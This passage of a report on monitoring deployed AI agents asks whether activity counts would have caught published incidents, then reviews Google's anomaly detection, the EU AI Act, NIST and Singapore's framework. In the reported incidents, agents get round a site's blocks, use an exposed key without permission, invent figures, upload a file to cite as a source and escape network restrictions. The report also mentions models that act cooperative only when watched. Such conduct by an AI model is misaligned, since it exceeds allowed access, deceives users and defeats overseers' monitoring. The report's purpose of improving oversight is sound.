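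Activity counts at OpenAI would probably not have revealed the breach, because an agent researching health spending is expected to send requests to statistics websites. The portal's operator had a better chance of noticing it. Albanese said that the site had blocked the agent and that the agent had found a way around the blocks. The number of refused requests from one visitor might have risen before the breach, but the published accounts don't say how many refusals there were or whether anyone was recording them. Public websites also refuse many harmless requests, so two or three refusals would mean little.

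### Large traces on small sites, and single actions

Activity that is negligible for an AI company can be enormous for the site that receives it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade.

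An alarm on the number of edits would have gone off almost immediately, but people rarely monitor a dormant wiki. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published the episode in September 2026, after rebuilding deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. This wording suggests that the company already knew about it, but doesn't show how it found out.

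Other incidents involved only one or two telling actions. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) lists six that OpenAI disclosed later that month. In one, a model answering a question about earnings in a California county used an exposed access key without permission. The model still couldn't get the figures, so it made some up and presented them as real.

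In another case, a user asked an unreleased model for a list of large lakes. The model worked out the correct answer, then uploaded a file to the internet to cite as a web source. The answer would have passed a correctness check, and one upload would barely have changed the number of tool calls. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives 25 May as the discovery date for both cases, but does not report what first revealed them or when the conduct occurred.

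OpenAI noticed a later incident much faster. On 20 September, an agent in training was trying to identify the author of a blog post when it got around the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mediafax reports that OpenAI's monitoring system detected this about 15 minutes later and that a person began reviewing it three minutes after that. But the run stopped only after about two and a half hours.

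OpenAI also found similar cases whose severity the system had underrated. When the agent didn't get the information it was looking for, some alerts classed this as a failure to reach the outside service, even though requests had gone out. An activity count would be unlikely to help here, because a handful of requests to a chatbot add very little to the activity in a training run. A count of connections outside an approved list could have worked if it included the route the agent used.

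Much less is public about two other cases. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, mention that an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March before someone caught it, but they don't say what revealed the exposure. The Ukrainian news site Bzh.life reports that Google's Gemini gained access to the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May 2026, but doesn't say what first revealed the incident or when it was discovered. It adds that people consider this the first known case of its kind, although Anthropic dates its own earliest incidents to April.

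### The incidents compared

None of these accounts clearly attributes a discovery to a rise in total activity. The GTG-1002 account comes closest. The alerts at Alibaba and AISI were about particular kinds of traffic.

| What the agent did | First signal | Time from act to notice | Would an activity count have moved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carried out most of GTG-1002's espionage campaign | "Sustained" activity; exact alert not stated | Not stated | Probably, for the accounts involved |
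| Mined cryptocurrency and opened an outside connection during training at Alibaba | Firewall alerts on forbidden traffic | Not stated | Yes for violations; unclear for total activity |
| Targeted real people and organisations during AISI's test | Alert on traffic through Tor | Up to three days | Unlikely for totals; data volume not stated |
| Broke into three organisations during Anthropic's tests | Review of old transcripts | At least 12 weeks for the earliest; others not stated | Yes for the run with 9,000 targets; unlikely for the others |
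| Accessed non-public files on the Medicare portal | Review of old runs | 54 days | Unlikely at OpenAI; perhaps for refusals at the portal |
| Posted on the dormant wiki | Outside researchers made it public; OpenAI's own first signal not stated | Not stated | Yes at the wiki; unclear at OpenAI |
| Used an exposed key; uploaded a file to cite it | Not stated | Not stated | No |
| Reached a public chatbot from OpenAI's training environment | Alert from OpenAI's monitoring system | About 15 minutes | Unlikely |
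| Exposed data at Meta | Not stated | Two hours | Not enough information |
| Entered three companies' systems during a test of Gemini | Not stated | Not stated | Not enough information |

Most of these accounts come from the organisations that ran the agents. Anthropic and AISI both said that they planned independent reviews with METR.

### Incidents that nobody noticed

The table includes only incidents that someone noticed and published, so even with more rows it couldn't show how often any signal works.

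Suppose agents cause 1,100 incidents in a year. Volume rises sharply in 100 of them, and a volume alarm catches 90. The other 1,000 leave volume unchanged, so the alarm misses them all. Reviewers also read some old transcripts and find about 20 of the incidents the alarm missed, or 2%. The public then learns of about 110 incidents. Volume was the first signal in 82% of those, but the alarm caught only 8% of all 1,100.

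If the reviewers read more and find half of what the alarm missed, the number of known incidents rises to 595. The share first revealed by volume falls to 15%, even though the alarm itself has not changed. A list of first signals therefore depends heavily on how hard people searched by other means. The reviews at Anthropic and OpenAI added to the public record incidents that had no known alert, and without those reviews the same alarms would look more successful.

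Detection delays are misleading for a similar reason. When someone finds an incident by reviewing old runs, the delay depends mainly on the date of the review. Anthropic found its April incidents after at least 12 weeks, but in the same review it would have found a break-in on 20 July after four days. As with Wu's silent failures, an average delay over known cases also leaves out the incidents that nobody has found.

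One discovery can also lead to another. OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic's review, and Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI that an OpenAI model had broken into a real website from a test environment that mistakenly had open internet access. OpenAI doesn't say whether Anthropic's notice led to that discovery, but the dates make it plausible. A plot of incidents by disclosure date would show a surge in late July, although some of the conduct was months old.

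Companies then choose what to publish. IT-Online reports that OpenAI admitted its disclosures had been ad hoc and less frequent than ideal. Under its new framework, OpenAI prioritises new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour, and findings that challenge assumptions about safety. This is reasonable if the aim is to help other developers, but repeated cases of a known behaviour, such as agents uploading files without asking, may never appear in a report.

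The cost of searching also biases which incidents become public. Information Age reports that OpenAI was using about 7,000 GPUs, at more than $500,000 a day, to review around 50 petabytes of data, and that it had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents. A shop that uses one agent for refunds can't search on that scale and has little reason to publish what it finds. AI companies' own tests, often run with safeguards removed, are therefore likely to be overrepresented among published incidents.

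Knowing the number of runs helps, but AISI's and Anthropic's rates still aren't comparable. AISI found unsanctioned actions in about one run in 12, and Anthropic found break-ins in about one in 23,500. AISI counted a wider range of conduct and had given its agents internet access, while most of Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations run without it. Both rates also omit anything the reviewers failed to recognise.

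An operator can estimate how many harmful runs a review misses by having a second team examine the same runs independently. If one team finds 10 harmful runs, the other finds 8, and 6 are on both lists, the estimated total is 10 × 8 / 6, or about 13. Together the teams have found 12, so about one is missing. The estimate will be too low if both teams tend to overlook the same runs. Planting harmful test runs avoids this problem because the operator knows how many there are, but the detection rate applies only to the kinds of harm the operator thought to plant.

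## What operators record and what standards and laws ask for

Anthropic and OpenAI could search months-old runs for misconduct because they had kept the transcripts. It is much less clear what ordinary operators keep, because many of the published figures come from companies that sell monitoring software.

### Baselines in security teams

Abnormal AI, which sells security software that looks for unusual behaviour, surveyed security professionals for a 2026 report on behavioural monitoring. According to Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior*, nearly half said their organisation was not at all effective at establishing and maintaining baselines for AI agents, while about two in five said it was very or extremely effective. The article doesn't give the sample size, and Abnormal AI benefits if customers see a gap in their defences.

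The two groups leave only about a tenth of respondents in the middle. This may be because only about half of the organisations had baselines for AI agents, so respondents from the others answered "not at all effective". The agents probably also differed. An agent that compiles the same report every night is much easier to describe with a baseline than one that takes on whatever its users ask for.

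Respondents seemed more confident than their coverage justified. About 72% said their organisation was better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from non-human identities, the accounts that software uses to log in, than from people. But 76.2% maintained baselines for user sign-ins, compared with roughly half for AI agents and a similar share for service accounts. Respondents may have been thinking of scheduled backups and similar jobs, which are very regular, whereas an agent may gather information from several systems and choose steps that nobody specified.

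One software company's security chief said it is hard to audit an agent that runs for only 30 seconds on a virtual machine. The security team may see the network traffic but not be able to tell which agent produced it, especially if another process created the agent for a single job. Such an agent also has no history, so an operator can only compare it with other agents that did similar work.

Just over half of the respondents said their organisation typically took at least four hours to investigate and repair an anomaly after detecting it. This figure covers all anomalies, including those unrelated to AI. If the shop in the earlier example took four hours and let its agent keep working, the agent would make another 48 refunds. Respondents most often named false positives and the difficulty of defining normal activity as obstacles to using more baselines. Even so, 43% expected AI agents to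 be their organisation's largest investment in behavioural monitoring over the next two years, more than three times the share for the next most common answer.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) provides a less commercial account. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports on three workshops with officials, companies and researchers and on a review of 87 papers. It collected opinions and did not measure how common each practice is. Participants said it was often unclear what to monitor and what an organisation planned to do after finding an anomaly. Some pointed out that employees use AI services through personal accounts, which leaves their employer without records. Others had trouble collecting logs from systems spread over many machines.

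Participants also mentioned the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where data is easy to get. Uptime and token counts are easy to get because most agent software already produces them. But participants also thought that organisations underuse their telemetry and should think harder about what they can learn from it about usage. An operator can make both mistakes at once, for example by charting total tokens every day without checking which tools account for a change.

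### Google's layered detection system

Google has built a product that uses measurements that take little compute to decide what a language model should read. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform* reports that Google unveiled the product, Agent Anomaly Detection, at its Cloud Next 26 conference. Help Net Security's *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* describes how it works in its private preview, which is open only to customers Google admits.

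Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* presents three layers of monitoring as a way to balance coverage against cost. While an agent works, its software sends logs and traces to the customer's storage. The first layer scans all of this data with statistical methods and small machine-learning models, and flags unusual sessions. In the second layer, a language model reads each flagged session and gives a verdict with a plain-language explanation. If a case needs a closer look, the third layer checks individual tool calls and their parameters.

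Google illustrates this with an agent that has a tool for listing a company's inventory. A user asks to see 100 items at a time, and the agent calls the tool repeatedly, starting further down the list each time, until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. The calls all succeed and break no explicit rule, but the first layer flags the session because they are numerous and repetitive. The language model then classifies the exchange as systematic copying of the catalogue by the user. The system reports "Resource exhaustion" with critical severity and a probability of 95%. It recommends limiting or blocking the user's access to the tool, requiring authorisation for bulk requests, and adding an alert for this pattern.

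The example suits a volume screen because copying a catalogue in one session takes many calls. At 100 items per call, a catalogue of 50,000 items takes 500 calls. A user who copies 2,000 items a day needs only 20 calls a day and finishes in 25 days, perhaps without any session looking unusual. To catch this, the system would have to combine each user's sessions.

The verdict is also less certain than the 95% suggests. The agent did what the user asked, with a tool it was allowed to use. A competitor might copy a catalogue this way, but so might a warehouse manager preparing for a stocktake, and the conversation may not show which one is asking. Google's overview gives no detection or false-positive rates, so customers can't tell how accurate the system's probabilities are.

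Many runs never reach the language model:

| Why the language model doesn't read a run | Example |
|---|---|
| The system cannot discover the agent | The customer built it with another toolkit, stores its logs outside the United States, or does not record prompts and responses |
| Nobody has enabled analysis for the agent | The agent appears in the list of monitored agents, but the system does not analyse its logs |
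| The first layer does not flag the session | The agent sends a refund to the wrong account after an ordinary number of calls |

The word "monitored" in the second row could easily mislead a manager. Google uses it for agents the system has recognised, even if the system has never analysed any of their runs. The recording requirement also excludes operators who keep OpenTelemetry's default, which leaves content out of traces.

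The third row matters most for an operator who has set everything up correctly. Google says its default detectors cover the manipulation of tool parameters, which could include a changed account number. But if only flagged sessions reach the language model, the first layer must flag such a session as unusual before the model can check it. Google's overview doesn't list the data the first layer uses. If the data include some of the text, this layer may catch cases that a screen based only on volume would miss.

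Google is working on a feature that would let customers define their own anomalies in plain language, along with fixed rules, and test them on past traffic. A shop could then add the account-number check for its refunds. The rule would have to run on every session to catch the misdirected refunds, and Google doesn't specify in its description of the feature whether it would.

The analysis runs separately from the agent, so it doesn't slow the agent down, but it can't stop the action it is examining. An application can retrieve the findings and use them to block later tool calls or halt a later turn. This could interrupt a user who is still working through the catalogue, but would be too late to stop a single call that deletes a database.

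Google also offers counts that depend on a judgement about content. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list metrics for a policy engine that allows or denies an agent's requests, including the numbers allowed and denied, response times and token use. Like other counts of refused actions, a count of denials is easier to interpret than a total of tool calls. But it still depends on the quality of the policies. An engine that allows everything will record no denials, which could falsely reassure operators.

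### Arguments for metrics and for content

Activity and volume metrics are useful because they are inexpensive and fast, preserve privacy and can cover many agents. However, they rarely show what an agent did or why, which is the argument for monitoring content.

Cost is the easiest of these to quantify. Srikumar and Nguyen use the example of a bank whose agents check new clients' identities, retrieve their credit histories and look for compliance risks. They argue that logging every model call, reasoning step and tool call would be impractically expensive, and that some of the data would belong to other companies. They don't estimate the bank's costs, but they report that Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which check a model's outputs for policy violations, once added 23% to the cost of running the model. Anthropic reduced this to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and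 a more expensive one only on what the light check flagged.

A rough calculation shows how such a saving could work. Suppose the light check uses no compute and the heavier check adds 23% to the compute for any traffic it examines. To keep the total increase at 1%, the operator can send only about 4% of traffic (1/23) to the heavier check. The other 96% gets only the light check, so coverage depends mostly on that check's quality. Anthropic's actual proportions may differ. A light check can also examine more than volume. OpenAI's small detectors, for example, inspect a model's internal activity.

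Human review also takes staff time and expertise. Srikumar and Nguyen note that security analysts already face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and cite a burnout figure of 71% among staff in security operations centres. A reviewer at the bank would also need enough knowledge of lending and compliance to tell a defensible decision from a discriminatory one. But alert overload is a weak argument for relying on metrics, because volume alarms also produce false positives, and a reviewer may need longer to dismiss each one without seeing the content.

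Metrics have a clearer advantage in speed and coverage. A control server can detect a missing heartbeat within minutes without analyzing the agent's task. It can do this for almost any agent that sends heartbeats, whatever toolkit its developers used, whereas Google's system has a long list of requirements.

Privacy is a more serious objection to recording content. Rao and colleagues note that some AI systems, such as therapy apps, handle very private information. They add that activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and that promises to business customers may also prevent sharing. Keeping only metrics avoids much of this problem, but an outsider may still be able to identify an agent's user from the times and details of the agent's activities, even if the agent's identifier reveals nothing about that person.

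Some designs check content without exposing it to many people or programs. In the May 2026 edition of its guidance on AI agents, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) describes a payroll agent used by Terminal 3, a company that sells privacy technology. Employees' salaries and bank details stay inside a protected hardware environment, and the agent works with reference numbers instead. Before each payroll run, the human resources director sets limits, including which records the agent may use and the most it may transfer in total. The protected environment checks every action against these limits, blocks any that exceed them and records each step.

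A shop could use the same principle for refunds. The agent would name the order, and the protected system would fill in the account number on file, so the agent couldn't send the money to an account it chose. The agent could still refund an order that didn't qualify. The case study has no test results and describes the company's own product, but it shows that strict checks on a payment don't require a reviewer to read the customer's bank details.

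The case for recording content is strongest when an operator needs to correct an agent as well as detect a problem. IMDA also describes a test by Google and Singaporean government agencies of agents that operate a computer through its screen. One agent, which helped people apply for social assistance, included unnecessary personal details in a significant number of cases. The testers had recorded its reasoning at each step, which showed that it sometimes considered the details relevant and sometimes assumed that it had to include everything it knew. They could then write more specific instructions. A count of completed applications would have shown no problem, and the finished forms would have shown the extra details but not why the agent included them.

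Agents' reasoning may become less useful for monitoring. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its newest model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. Rao and colleagues cite a prediction that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax", such as using slightly less capable models, to keep agents' reasoning useful for monitoring. They also cite concerns that a model could appear cooperative when it expects to be watched and pursue other goals when detection is unlikely.

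These developments would weaken monitoring of an agent's reasoning more than monitoring of its tool calls. The arguments of a tool call have to remain readable because, for example, a payment service needs a real account number to make a transfer. An operator could therefore still check what an agent did, even if its reasoning became an unreliable guide to why. Less readable reasoning would not make counts more informative, since counts contain even less evidence of intent.

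Srikumar and Nguyen propose tiering, which means monitoring agents more closely the riskier their work is. They say engineering budgets currently drive how closely agents are monitored. Under their proposal, an agent that checks loan applications for compliance would get much more scrutiny than one that summarises meetings. The number of agents that need scrutiny is probably growing. Srikumar and Nguyen report that tools for actions such as editing files, running code or making financial transactions rose from 27% of agents' tools in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

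If an operator chooses runs to review by risk rather than volume, a loan agent that makes an ordinary number of calls can still get a full review, because the operator decided beforehand that its work mattered. But an agent with a harmless task can still do unexpected things, like the OpenAI model that uploaded a file while answering a question about lakes. Operators should therefore assign the tier based on what the agent can do, including its access to the internet, as well as its task.

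Some people would rather restrict agents than monitor them, and restrictions can prevent some failures that nobody predicted. Blocking internet access would have prevented all six intrusions that Anthropic found in its tests, even if nobody had predicted how the agents would carry them out. Srikumar and Nguyen understate what restrictions can do when they argue that restrictions only work against failures someone has predicted, whereas monitoring can catch the others. Still, many agents need the internet or a payment tool to do their jobs, and a restriction can't separate correct payments from wrong ones unless it checks the details.

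### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains some of the most detailed legal duties on monitoring. They apply to high-risk systems, which include many used in recruitment, credit scoring and access to public benefits. The shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, but an agent that ranks job applicants usually would.

The high-risk duties do not yet apply. A 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Because regulators have not yet enforced these duties, we cannot tell from practice how much detail they would expect, and the assessments below are based on the wording of the Act.

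The Act distinguishes between the provider, which develops a system or puts it on the market under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it.

| Article | Main duty | Would uptime and volume records be enough for an agent that ranks applicants? |
|---|---|---|
| 12, record-keeping | The provider must build the system so that it automatically logs events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring its operation | Almost certainly not, because they contain no information about the rankings |
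| 14, human oversight | The provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, notice anomalies, interpret and override its output, and stop it | No, although they help people see whether it is running |
| 26, duties of deployers | The deployer must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs | Possibly for the duty to keep logs, but not for the article as a whole |
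| 72, monitoring after sale | The provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, to check that it still complies with the Act | No, because compliance also depends on accuracy, robustness and security |

Article 12 lists what to log only for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Those systems must record when each use began and ended, the database they searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Logs from other systems must still help identify situations in which the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A provider might argue that start times and error counts are enough because the article gives no list for its system, but discrimination is an obvious risk for an agent that ranks applicants, and nobody could detect it from a count of the applications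 processed.

To investigate discrimination, it might be enough to record the information the agent used about each applicant, how it ranked them and any change a recruiter made, so the provider may not have to log every word. Such a record still contains content, but it may be much shorter than the full trace and expose less of the applicants' personal data.

Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to interpret its output and decide not to use it, so they have to see that output. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine, which a dashboard full of green indicators could encourage. Activity metrics do help meet the article's requirement for a way to interrupt the system, because a person can hardly stop an agent without knowing that it is running.

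Article 26 gives deployers the most room to rely on minimal records. A deployer must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and keep the logs it controls for an appropriate period of at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. If the provider's system produces only basic logs, the deployer may meet the record-keeping duty by storing them. The provider would then have failed to comply with Article 12, but the deployer would still be unable to reconstruct what happened.

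A deployer must also suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. A deployer with poor records is less likely to have such a reason. An organisation that monitors only uptime could therefore suspend its systems less often than a more careful one, even if its systems are no safer. Deployers must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, which partly counteracts this problem because competent overseers should ask for better information.

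Counts have a larger role under Article 72, which concerns trends over a system's whole life. A provider could use them to notice that deployers have started using the agent for a new purpose, or that recruiters are overriding its rankings more often. It would then have to examine individual rankings to find out whether the system had become less accurate. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems, and a separate total for each system would be of little help with that.

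### NIST's categories and Singapore's framework

Rao and colleagues' report for NIST sets no duties, so no record can satisfy or violate it. Its six categories of monitoring do help to show how much of the task activity metrics cover:

| Category | Example of a useful activity or volume metric | Information that has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Sudden change in calls per job | Whether the agent's results are correct |
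| Operations | Uptime, latency and error rate | Indirect costs, such as human labour |
| Human factors | Number of interruptions by users | What users intended and how well they understood the agent |
| Security | Burst of requests from one account | Whether the requests serve an attack |
| Compliance | Number of requests a policy engine denied | Whether permitted actions complied with the law |
| Large-scale impacts | Growth in use | Effects on people and society |

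Uptime and volume belong mainly to the operations category, which relatively few of the workshop comments and papers covered. This may mean that organisations already know how to monitor their infrastructure, or only that participants were more interested in other subjects.

The report also explains why NIST could not just publish a list of metrics with limits for each. Participants and researchers often described monitoring as specific to each use. An error rate that is acceptable in a brainstorming tool may be intolerable in one that handles medical records. Once a system is in use, the correct answers needed to calculate its error rate are often late, expensive or unavailable, so an operator may have no reliable way to calculate it. This helps explain the appeal of uptime, which an operator can calculate without those answers.

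Singapore's guidance is more practical. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a statement by the country's digital ministry (MDDI), describes a framework that recommends measures to organisations rather than requiring them. IMDA published the first version in January 2026 and a revised one in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies.

The January version of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organisations decide what monitoring is for before choosing what to log. Stopping an agent in real time requires different data from investigating an incident afterwards. IMDA gives priority to high-risk activities such as changing database records and making financial transactions. For investigations, it recommends logging and tracing each step of an agent's work and the interactions between agents.

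One of IMDA's example alerts is based on volume and is triggered when an agent makes too many repeated tool calls within a set time. Other examples include attempts at unauthorised access, statistical methods that look for unusual behaviour, and agents that monitor other agents. Under this scheme, the organisation should decide in advance how to respond to each type of alert. Staff might review a minor alert at a scheduled time, while a more serious one could pause the agent until a person has examined it. This addresses the complaint at NIST's workshops that organisations don't know what to do with an anomaly after they find it.

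IMDA also wants people to approve certain actions before an agent takes them, especially irreversible or high-stakes ones. Unusual behaviour can also require approval, in one example when a delivery agent chooses a route twice as long as the median. This threshold is numerical, but it applies to the substance of the agent's decision.

In the May version of its guidance, IMDA describes logging as a record of an agent's actions, decisions and interactions across all of its components. Both versions also suggest logging the agent's plan and reasoning so that the user can evaluate them. An organisation that recorded only uptime and volume would not be following this guidance. RAND's *Recording Agent and Model Activity, Tool Invocation, and Prompt Chains* also recommends recording tool calls and sequences of prompts, but it mostly lists commercial products and does not specify how much detail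 to keep.

The May version adds uses for counts that don't require anyone to judge whether an agent's volume is normal. One is a rate limit, which caps the number of tool calls an agent can make. In Google's example, a limit of 50 calls would have stopped the agent after 5,000 items, whether or not the user had a good reason to want the rest. A legitimate user would then have to ask for permission, which is inconvenient but much less serious than losing a whole catalogue to a competitor.

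IMDA also recommends monitoring the people who oversee agents by measuring how often they override an agent's proposals and how quickly they respond. If a reviewer approves 200 requests in an hour, each gets an average of 18 seconds. The requests may all have been simple, or the reviewer may have stopped reading them. To find out, the organisation has to check a sample of the approvals for mistakes.
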